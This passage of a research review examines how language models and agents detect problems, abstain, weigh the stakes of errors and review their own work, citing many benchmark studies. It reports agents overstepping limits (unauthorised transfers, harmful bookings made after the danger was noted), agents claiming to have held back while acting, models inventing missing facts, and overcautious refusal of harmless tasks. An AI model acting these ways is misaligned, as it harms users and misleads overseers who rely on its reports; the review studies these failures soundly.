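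Faulty tools are another source of error. If a tool silently returns the wrong shop's name, as in Tao and Yin's experiment, the model may show no uncertainty about its answer and have no evidence of the mistake. Lin and colleagues conclude that examining the model can't reveal this kind of uncertainty, so someone has to check the tool or compare its result with another source.

Li, Yu and colleagues found that restarting a research task when final confidence was low worked better than interrupting the agent during the run. Searching and reading web pages changes very little, so the agent can safely start again. But an agent that deletes files or sends messages may do harm before its confidence becomes informative.

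## Does abstention reproduce what experts do?

An agent that doubts its answer still has to decide what to do. Researchers mostly test one response, which is abstention (declining to answer). *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give the dog. The owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight, so a model that names a dose has made up part of the answer.

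The nurse who stopped at the incubator had not been asked a question that she could decline to answer. Abstention may use some of the abilities she used, but how many depends on why the model should abstain.

### Reasons to abstain

| Reason | Example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The birthday of a little-known person | It doesn't know the answer |
| Underspecified question | The dog's dose without her weight | A necessary fact is missing, or the question has several meanings |
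| False premise | Why a patient's stroke caused a rash, when there was no stroke | The question assumes something untrue |
| Outdated information | Who holds an office that changed hands after training | The world may have changed |
| No settled answer | Whether there is life on other planets | Nobody can currently settle the matter |

When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a sound question, it only has to doubt its answer, not its frame. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

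The clearest reason to challenge how a question is framed is a false premise, because any direct answer would rest on the mistake. Outdated information is similar but harder to notice. The question looks normal and the model may have learned a clear answer, so it has to detect that its training text may be out of date.

Underspecified questions vary in how easy it is to notice what is missing. A missing weight prevents a calculation that depends on it, but a gap in a patient's notes may not interrupt the task, so a reader has to know what the notes should contain to notice it. Questions with no settled answer often sound as if they have one, but a model can learn to recognise the familiar ones without questioning anything.

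A single abstention score can therefore combine noticing a problem in the situation with doubting one's own judgement, which Kahneman and Klein treated as separate skills.

### How well models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

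The 20 models tested did almost perfectly on one set of famous unknowns, but on a set of medical cases with missing details, they almost never abstained when they should have. Size made little difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less when they should have, even on mathematics and science. Giving them more reasoning tokens improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more needless abstentions.

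Those models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. The models could abstain in both versions.

When the right answer was available, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1% and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2%. Removing the right answer raised these figures to 74.1%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Across the eight models, the increase averaged only about five percentage points and was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

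Many of the abstentions in Astra's 63.0% were probably sensible rather than overcautious, because Astra seems to have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. The published scores imply that when the right answer was available and Astra chose to answer, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost always answered.

Astra was much worse at detecting when the right answer had been removed. It chose the right answer about 34% of the time when that answer was among the options. Without it, abstentions rose by 11 percentage points and wrong answers by about 23. Astra therefore seems to have chosen a wrong answer in roughly two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen the right one. On this test, it was fairly good at assessing its own knowledge but poor at detecting when none of the options was right, which is roughly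 the reverse of what Kahneman and Klein found in experts.

That result comes from one model on one unusual task. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

Agents have a similar difficulty. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed by one change, which made the second unsafe or impossible to complete properly. In one altered task, the version in a file's own data was 2024, but the official register listed 2025. An agent succeeded on a pair only if it did the first task and abstained from the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

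The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool, which blocks the work (67% of pairs), and worst when two sources conflicted, which an agent can ignore and still finish (28%).

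Current models can therefore abstain much more than AbstentionBench might suggest, but many still can't reliably tell when they should.

### Recognising the problem and answering anyway

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it fails to detect the problem, or it may detect the problem and answer anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the first is a failure of monitoring and the second a failure of control.

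In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found signs of the second in five reasoning models. They gave the models mathematics problems with flaws such as a missing quantity, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Some failed by inventing the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and giving an answer. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that information was missing.

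The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circling cases, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" at some point. They also trained probes on the models' internal activity to tell answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time.

This is good evidence that the networks contained useful information about the flaw, but weaker evidence that the models had recognised it, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A long attempt can also be interrupted at many points, which gives the model many chances to answer "I don't know". The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

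*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition more directly, by checking whether the reasoning trace mentioned that something was missing. A version of Qwen3 mentioned this on 52.9% of unanswerable problems but abstained on only 21.1%. A smaller DeepSeek model mentioned it on 45.3% and abstained on 18.6%.

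Monitoring without control accounted for a minority of the failures. Of the problems that Qwen3 should have declined but didn't, its trace mentioned the missing information in about 40%. For the DeepSeek model, the figure was about a third. The remaining traces contained no sign that the model had noticed.

*AgentAbstain* reports a higher figure for agents. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received it in a tool's output. But an agent can receive information without noticing it, just as the trainee nurse had all four temperature readings and missed what they showed.

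Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to connect monitoring to control. As a model reasoned, a probe estimated at the end of each segment how likely the problem was to be unanswerable. If the estimate was high enough, the software inserted a warning that information might be missing, along with instructions not to make assumptions and to stop if the model depended on any. It also let the model finish early.

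On one set of problems, this raised the abstention rate of the weakest model from 16.9% to 60.9%, and that of the strongest from 54.2% to 78.2%. Their accuracy on answerable problems fell by one or two percentage points. Letting the models finish early without the instruction led them to invent more answers, so they needed the instruction as well as the early stop.

Gu and colleagues instead trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. After training, Qwen3 mentioned missing information in 72.9% of unanswerable problems and abstained on 72.4%, which almost closed the gap between noticing and abstaining. But it still failed to notice the missing information in more than a quarter of these problems. The training also reduced its accuracy on answerable questions from 97.5% to 93.4%.

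### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Models often identify missing information early in a reasoning trace and then keep reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that the models they tested needed at most about the first quarter of the trace to identify what was missing. The rest of the trace may have been wasted, or may have led the models to answer anyway.

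They first compared the models with 83 people who had passed an attention check. Participants decided whether each question was answerable, then solved it or described what was missing. They recognised unanswerable questions better than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and took about as long over both. The reasoning models were worse than people at abstaining, and their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. When people answered an unanswerable question, it was often because they had filled the gap with a reasonable assumption, such as taking "the prime minister" to mean their own.

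The researchers then trained four small models with a reward for stopping soon after they noticed a gap:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k) / n

Here a is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12 instead, the reward is about 0.92.

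A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in practice the models mentioned it at about the same point or earlier, and their traces became 44% shorter. The paper reports two figures for the average rise in correct abstention, 15 and 18 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, compared with nine under a simple length penalty.

Efficiency probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in abstention. A reward based only on correct answers and abstentions also improved it, and the models had plenty of practice because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The new reward's clearest benefit was combining better abstention with shorter reasoning and little loss of accuracy. The models were small, and their instructions included a warning that information might be missing.

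### Why guessing pays

Models may also answer too readily because developers reward them for guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, partly because most tests don't penalize guessing.

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

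They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose three points by answering, so it should abstain. One that is 95% sure would expect to gain half a point.

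The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from test scores. The results from *AbstentionBench* are consistent with the argument. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model after each stage of training, and it got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

Rewarding abstention can help, but it is easy to overdo. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varied the share of unanswerable questions used to train a search agent. With none, the agent refused 0.5% of test questions and got 47% right. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, it refused 52%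 and got 31% right. The answers it did give were more accurate, but it also refused many questions it could have got right.

A more basic objection is that penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model can detect that it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. But a model asked how far to turn up the incubator could be 95% confident of the right setting for a cold baby. With a 90% confidence threshold, it should then answer, even though the baby has an infection. The scoring rule gives the model a reason to abstain when it is unsure of the answer, but doesn't help it detect a problem with the question.

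Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a reply about mobile phones may look correct to anyone who sees only the question and answer, even if the person asking about phones meant landlines. They also accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and other ways to express uncertainty, such as asking a question or leaving out a doubtful detail. They returned to the incentive argument in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

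### Refusing and the alternatives

Experts who suspected trouble rarely just refused to continue. The nurse who distrusted a test strip asked for a laboratory test, the commander at the plastics factory sent men to the roof, and the surgeon gave himself five more minutes. The cruiser commander doubted the missile report but kept up his defences.

The cruiser commander's response is especially hard to classify as either answering or abstaining, because he reached a conclusion, acted on it and prepared to be wrong. *AbstentionBench* can count a reply with enough caveats as an abstention. *AgentAbstain* doesn't count an agent as abstaining if it expresses doubt but takes the action anyway. The same cautious response could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

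Refusing to answer also leaves the situation unchanged, which may be fine when a dog can wait an hour for a pill but not when a baby has sepsis.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that an agent pause before using a tool while software checks whether the agent has the required information, has confirmed the facts it is relying on and has permission to act. If not, the software blocks the action, and the agent asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check (similar to the surgeon's deadline) or hands the decision to a person. If a manager asks an agent to give Sarah a bonus, for example, the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.

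In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, this kind of system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the agent had permission to act. But the system works from requirements written in advance, so it can detect a payment with no recipient more easily than a complete, authorised request that rests on a misunderstanding.

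A clarifying question is often more useful than a refusal because the user learns what is missing. If a model asks how much the dog weighs, the owner can supply the answer, and any reader can see that the model noticed the right gap. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents given incomplete instructions made up the missing values instead of asking. Their own test accepts either a refusal or a clarifying question, so its main score doesn't show which models ask good questions.

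Asking a good question can require another frame. The trainee couldn't have told a model whether the baby had an infection, but she could have said that its temperature had fallen four times. A model would have reason to ask about the earlier readings only if it was already considering an explanation other than the baby being cold.

### What an abstention score can measure

A model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions mostly measures how willing it is to abstain. Testing whether it can tell when to abstain also requires matched questions that it should answer, which Wilcox and colleagues and *AgentAbstain* both used. Even then, a model may abstain for the wrong reason. After the intervention by Liu, Liu and colleagues, their weakest model abstained on 60.9% of unanswerable problems but correctly explained the flaw in only 53.2%.

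Checking the model's explanation makes the test closer to problem identification, because the model has to say what is wrong. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that *AbstentionBench* classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so a model could get full credit without distinguishing a gap in its own knowledge from a missing fact or a false premise.

Models can also flag a problem too late to avoid harm. In one *AgentAbstain* task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, agents acted but also claimed to have held back. A test based only on the final message could count these runs as successes.

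Most of these tests also give the model an option to abstain or a warning that information may be missing. These cues alert the model to a possible problem, as Gregg's written cases alerted nurses, so the tests provide little evidence of whether it would detect a problem during ordinary work.

A closer test would give an agent a routine job, such as formatting a hospital ward's charts, and include a chart in which a baby's temperature falls at every reading. Researchers could record whether the agent mentions the trend, at which reading, and whom it tells. An agent that alerted a doctor and finished the formatting would have done much the same as the nurse, but an abstention score would show only that it completed the task.

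## Do language models judge how much an error would matter?

Whether a model should act on an answer depends on its confidence and on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with holding back. A model that is 95% sure can reasonably act when sorting holiday photographs, but perhaps not when setting a drug dose.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining costs c, because someone else then has to do the work. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected cost is (1 − p)L if it answers and c if it abstains. Answering is cheaper when

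(1 − p)L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L

Suppose abstaining carries a loss of c = 1 and the model's answer has a probability of p = 95% of being correct. If an error carries a loss of 10, the model should answer when p is above 90%. Here it should answer, because the expected loss from answering is 0.5. If an error carries a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 99% and the expected loss from answering is 5, so the model should abstain. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score is therefore not enough to decide whether to answer, because the decision also depends on the loss from an error.

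DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for agents that can pass a decision to a person. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss. The same bias adds more loss when the stakes are high. If escalating has a loss of 1 and the threshold is 99%, a model that overstates its chance of being right by four percentage points will act when its true chance is 95%, for an expected loss of 5. With a 90% threshold, it will act when its true chance is 86%, for an expected loss of 1.4.

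Holding back can be riskier than acting. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, experts graded the harm from omitting a necessary action as well as the harm from taking a wrong one. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classic medical rule that weighs both. A doctor should treat when the chance of disease exceeds harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is to a healthy patient and benefit is to a sick one. If antibiotics help an infected baby 19 times as much as they harm a healthy one, the threshold is 5%, so a nurse can be right to fetch the doctor even when they think the baby is probably fine.

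Experts also consider whether they could undo an error, whether someone would catch it, and how much time they have. These factors change the numbers in the rule. Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 100, but a colleague catches 95% of errors in time, and correcting each one causes a loss of 1. The average loss per error is then about 6, the threshold falls to 83%, and the model should answer at 95% confidence. Or suppose nobody is checking, but the patient is getting worse and holding back would cause a loss of 10. The threshold is then 90%, and the model should still answer at 95% confidence.

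A model usually has to work out these numbers itself, and the action it is considering may affect them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back what an agent has read and concluded, but can't always undo what the agent has done to the outside world. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an early irreversible step can also rule out later corrections. The harm from a mistaken early step therefore includes much of what follows it. The rule also leaves out a third option, gathering more information first.

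### Changing the penalty

The simplest way to test whether a model considers the stakes is to vary the stated penalty for errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure.

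On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models answered almost every question, however large the penalty for an error. When an error cost at least ten points, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but its choices about whether to answer matched what that confidence implied only 19% of the time. The researchers then used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. All ten models lost fewer points, and GPT-5-nano's losses almost disappeared.

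Stated confidence also barely changed with the penalty, as it should, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The models failed in deciding whether to answer. The prompt may have contributed by telling them to give their best answer, but adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough made little difference. Most of the models were small and from 2025, so newer and larger models may do better.

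Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a possible reason for this behaviour in six older models. In one condition, a wrong answer lost a point and a right answer earned nothing, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When the researchers offered the same gains and losses as a gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently weigh the gains and losses, but often failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their confidence. Giving the models these three tasks in separate prompts improved their scores in nearly every high-penalty test, but listing all three in one prompt didn't reliably help.

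Models respond better when given the threshold itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, and it abstained more often as the threshold rose. If anything, it was too cautious, abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46% when its measured confidence was 80%. Abstaining in this test meant asking a better-informed model for help, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to abstain.

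The researchers also changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident. It abstained 7.0% of the time at the most confident setting and 66.5% at the least confident. Confidence therefore influences whether models abstain, and the weak step may be converting a penalty for errors into a confidence threshold for answering. That conclusion combines experiments on different models, though, and nobody has tested all the steps in one current model.

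Reasoning seems to help with the conversion. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked models to predict real decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. When an error was four times as bad as passing the case on, a model should have acted only if its prediction was more than 75% likely to be correct.

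| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B: correct choices | GPT-5-mini: correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

When the researchers did not say how much an error would matter, the models differed in how readily they passed a case on. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or pass the case on when the expected accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. By the threshold rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as asking for help, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. Someone who replaces one model with the other may therefore change how the system weighs errors without realising it.

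A model's answers should also depend on which error is penalized. Liu, Ding and colleagues gave four older open models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each had a high or low risk of diabetes. They told the models that missing a case was up to 20 times worse than a false alarm, or the reverse. A larger penalty for missed cases should make "high" more likely, and a larger penalty for false alarms should make it less likely. Answers consistently shifted as expected for both errors in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Larger numbers mostly shifted the answers in the same direction, whichever error they described.

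Simple classifiers could nevertheless use every model's internal activity to identify which error was supposed to be worse. They could also use it to predict the patient's risk about as accurately as standard statistical methods. The models' internal activity contained both pieces of information, but the models usually didn't combine them correctly. These models answered without reasoning first. Qwen3.5-9B also made little use of a stated cost when it answered that way.

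*ContextAdapt* (2026) compared high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same scenarios. Across 12 models, 93.7% of responses were appropriate at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. Some comparisons showed a large difference in the opposite direction. In one, the share of appropriate responses from Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes.

### Estimating how serious an error is

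Outside experiments, a task rarely comes with a stated penalty, so a model has to estimate one. The right estimate depends on the details of the case. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) grades a dose ten times too high as more serious than one ten times too low. It puts a failure to replace magnesium in its most serious category if the patient's level is dangerously low. (No clinician reviewed these grades.)

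Software companies face a similar problem when outsiders report security flaws and they must decide which to fix first. They rate severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10, divided into levels such as low, medium and high. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to rate 240 flaws whose severity the vendor and the reporter had already agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt got the level right 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always choosing "medium".

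The models overrated flaws much more often than they underrated them. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as such. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to treat harm described as possible in a report as demonstrated, and to assume the worst case when information was missing. Reports seldom give a reason to rule out worse harm, so a low rating is hard to justify, while one plausible attack is enough to support a high one.

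Assuming the worst makes almost everything look serious, which gives little help to a team that has to choose what to fix first. The models in this study are now old, but a newer one made a similar mistake in a follow-up case when it inferred that an attacker could take over an account, which the report hadn't claimed. The agreed ratings aren't certain either, since two published ratings disagreed for three of the four reports in the follow-up.

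Models don't overrate severity in every field. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians and language models rated chatbot conversations about suicide. In 4.5% of the comparisons, GPT-4o missed a high potential for harm that a clinician had identified, and in 3.9% it identified one that the clinician hadn't. The clinicians agreed that the potential for harm was high in 106 ratings, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 23% and GPT-5.2 missed 15%.

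People also disagree about severity, so a model that differs from one expert isn't necessarily wrong. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), safety scores for diagnoses from a group of models correlated with those of expert panels at 0.52, while scores from a second human panel correlated at 0.29. The second panel scored only 30 cases, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that models can sometimes judge severity about as well as qualified people when asked to.

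### Knowing the stakes and acting on them

An agent can recognise a danger when asked about it and still cause the harm. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents had near-perfect knowledge of risks in general, but were worse at spotting the same risks in a particular situation and worse still at avoiding them when they acted.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap with 600 office tasks. In one, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, and no page contains a warning.

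Models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without reasoning and 18% to 52% with it. When the user's instruction mentioned the danger in one sentence, they made it in 1% to 22% of runs. The researchers also showed the models the relevant pages separately and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmful bookings they made with reasoning were ones they had said to stop.

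In more than 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model described the conflict in its reasoning trace before confirming the booking. In one run, the agent wrote in its trace that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked the scan anyway.

However, the set-up may have made the agents look more reckless than they were. They could see only the current screen and the two before it, and the software didn't pass on their reasoning from earlier steps. An agent could therefore have identified the danger and lost that information before the final click, which probably explains part of the gap between what the agents knew and what they did. Zhou and colleagues paused one model on the last page and asked it whether to go ahead. It said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the warning information was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when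 it had been in an earlier email.

To test whether the kind of harm mattered, the researchers replaced some of the safety limits with budget limits. A DeepSeek model with reasoning broke the budget limits in 93% of runs and the matching safety limits in 53%. It seems to have given some weight to safety, but it also broke 39% of the budget limits that the user had stated directly, so it may instead have treated budgets as negotiable.

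### Irreversible actions

An agent that considered whether its actions could be undone would be especially careful before sending money or deleting files. In *AgentAbstain*, the test of simulated workplaces described in the previous section, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that agents correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report, so they were no more careful when their actions had effects.

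This is only indirect evidence about stakes, because an agent can easily undo some changes, such as creating a draft, while a wrong report may lead someone to make a serious mistake. Individual cases are more informative. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should not have, and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

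### What a developer asks for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes being helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but keeps absolute prohibitions for "some especially high-stakes behaviors". Under the threshold rule, a prohibition amounts to setting L so high that no level of confidence would justify the action, so the model doesn't have to estimate the stakes. No such prohibition covers booking a spa session, so avoiding the harm to Mei depends on the model's judgement.

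A developer can publish these aims without having achieved them. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 made none of the harmful bookings, as Anthropic would want, but it completed only 78.4% of the harmless ones. When it failed to complete one, it had usually stopped without confirming. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made 3.6% of the harmful bookings at its lowest reasoning setting and completed 83.6% of the harmless ones.

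Which model is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one booking in 100 were dangerous, then over 10,000 bookings GPT-6.1 Sol would make about four harmful ones that Claude Opus 5.5 would avoid, but it would also complete about 515 more harmless ones. Claude would be the better choice if a harmful booking were more than about 140 times as bad as an unfinished harmless one, as booking a hot tub for a pregnant woman may well be.

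## Can expert practices for noticing problems be built into models?

The agents that booked the hot tub usually had the information they needed, and some described the danger before confirming the booking. Researchers have tried giving models several habits that help experts notice trouble and act on it.

### Predicting what should happen

The commander at the plastics factory noticed the missing white smoke because he already knew when it should appear. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar habit. In simulated household and science tasks, the agents planned up to five actions at a time and wrote down what they expected some of those actions to do. Software compared each expectation with the result. If they didn't match, it cancelled the remaining actions and the agent made a new plan.

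In one run, an agent planned to pick up a pear and then go to the sofa. The next image showed that the robot had picked up nothing, so the agent stopped and replanned. An agent without expectations continued to the sofa without the pear.

Agents that planned actions in batches without writing down what they expected scored 5 to 10 points lower, out of 100, than agents that looked at each result before choosing the next action. Writing down expectations recovered almost all of that loss and used about a third fewer tokens than going one step at a time. It brought no further gain. The average difference from the step-by-step agents was 0.05 points across 28 comparisons, so writing down expectations does not seem to have made the agents more observant.

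The agents also made no predictions for actions such as looking and examining, about 60% of the total, because the results are hard to predict. An experienced nurse does have expectations when she looks at a baby, and those were the ones that mattered in the incubator case. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a result can match the expectation even when the strategy is wrong. If an agent turns up an incubator, the incubator will get warmer as expected, even if the baby has an infection.

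*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied mistakes that produce no visible mismatch. Six models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, and software simulated the results. Some mistakes stopped a plan immediately, such as trying to chop without holding a knife. Others stayed hidden, such as preparing salad on a board that had just held raw chicken. The researchers tested two additional instructions on GPT-5.4, separately and together.

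| Added instruction | Immediate failures per plan | Hidden failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track how each action changes the kitchen | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for safety hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking changes didn't reduce the hidden failures, probably because the model wasn't tracking the right changes. It can correctly predict that the lettuce will end up chopped without considering the bacteria. Feedback on the result of each action didn't help either. Agents that received it had almost no immediate failures but nearly two hidden ones per plan.

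Checking for hazards did help, but someone has to think of the hazard first. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a working agent system protected by thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These defences stopped 87% of incidents from recurring but did not prevent any new kinds of incident. The most effective way to detect failures was to have a person read the output.

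### Telling a model to be suspicious

Skilled forecasters begin a shift by looking for the problem of the day, which directs their attention before anything has gone wrong. The simplest way to get a model to do the same is to tell it to look for problems, but in tests by Wagner and by Fox and colleagues, such instructions led models to object to many sound questions and correct texts.

*PremiseSQL* shows how much such an instruction can change the kind of mistake a model makes. Silently filling gaps fell from 81% of the failures analysed to 31%, while reading too much into limited evidence rose from 1.5% to 58%. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how many failures the instruction prevented.

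*PreFlect* (2026) tries to make a model's error checking more selective. Its prompt asks a "hyper-vigilant" reviewer to examine an agent's plan before the agent acts and to flag at most two errors, and only ones that would make the task fail. The reviewer also receives a list of error types and examples of past successes and failures. In signal detection terms, the two-error limit raises the criterion, which should reduce false alarms. Only the list and examples could improve sensitivity, by giving the reviewer something specific to look for, as experience does for a nurse.

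### Review by a fresh instance

A newcomer can break a team's fixation partly because they have no earlier explanation to defend. Developers can easily imitate this by opening a new session and showing the model only the finished work. This may help, since the models in Tsui's experiments corrected errors in a user's message more readily than errors in their own replies.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the idea on 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways.

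| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

Reviewing the work alone in a new session was clearly better than reviewing it a second time in the old session, but not significantly better than reviewing it once there. Song first reported a significant advantage over the single review, but later excluded one set of same-session reviews because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files.

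Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real flaws that the model introduced itself, so the last column probably understates how often the reviewers were right. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't test whether a new session helps a model find mistakes it made and believed.

More rounds of review can make results worse. In another of Song's experiments, described in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a second round increased false positives by 62%.

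A different model may be a better reviewer than a new session of the same one. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer but rejected 35% of the correct answers. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

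Self-review did little harm, mainly because the model usually repeated its correct answer after the reviewer rejected it. It did so in 15 of the 18 cases and switched to a wrong answer in the other three.

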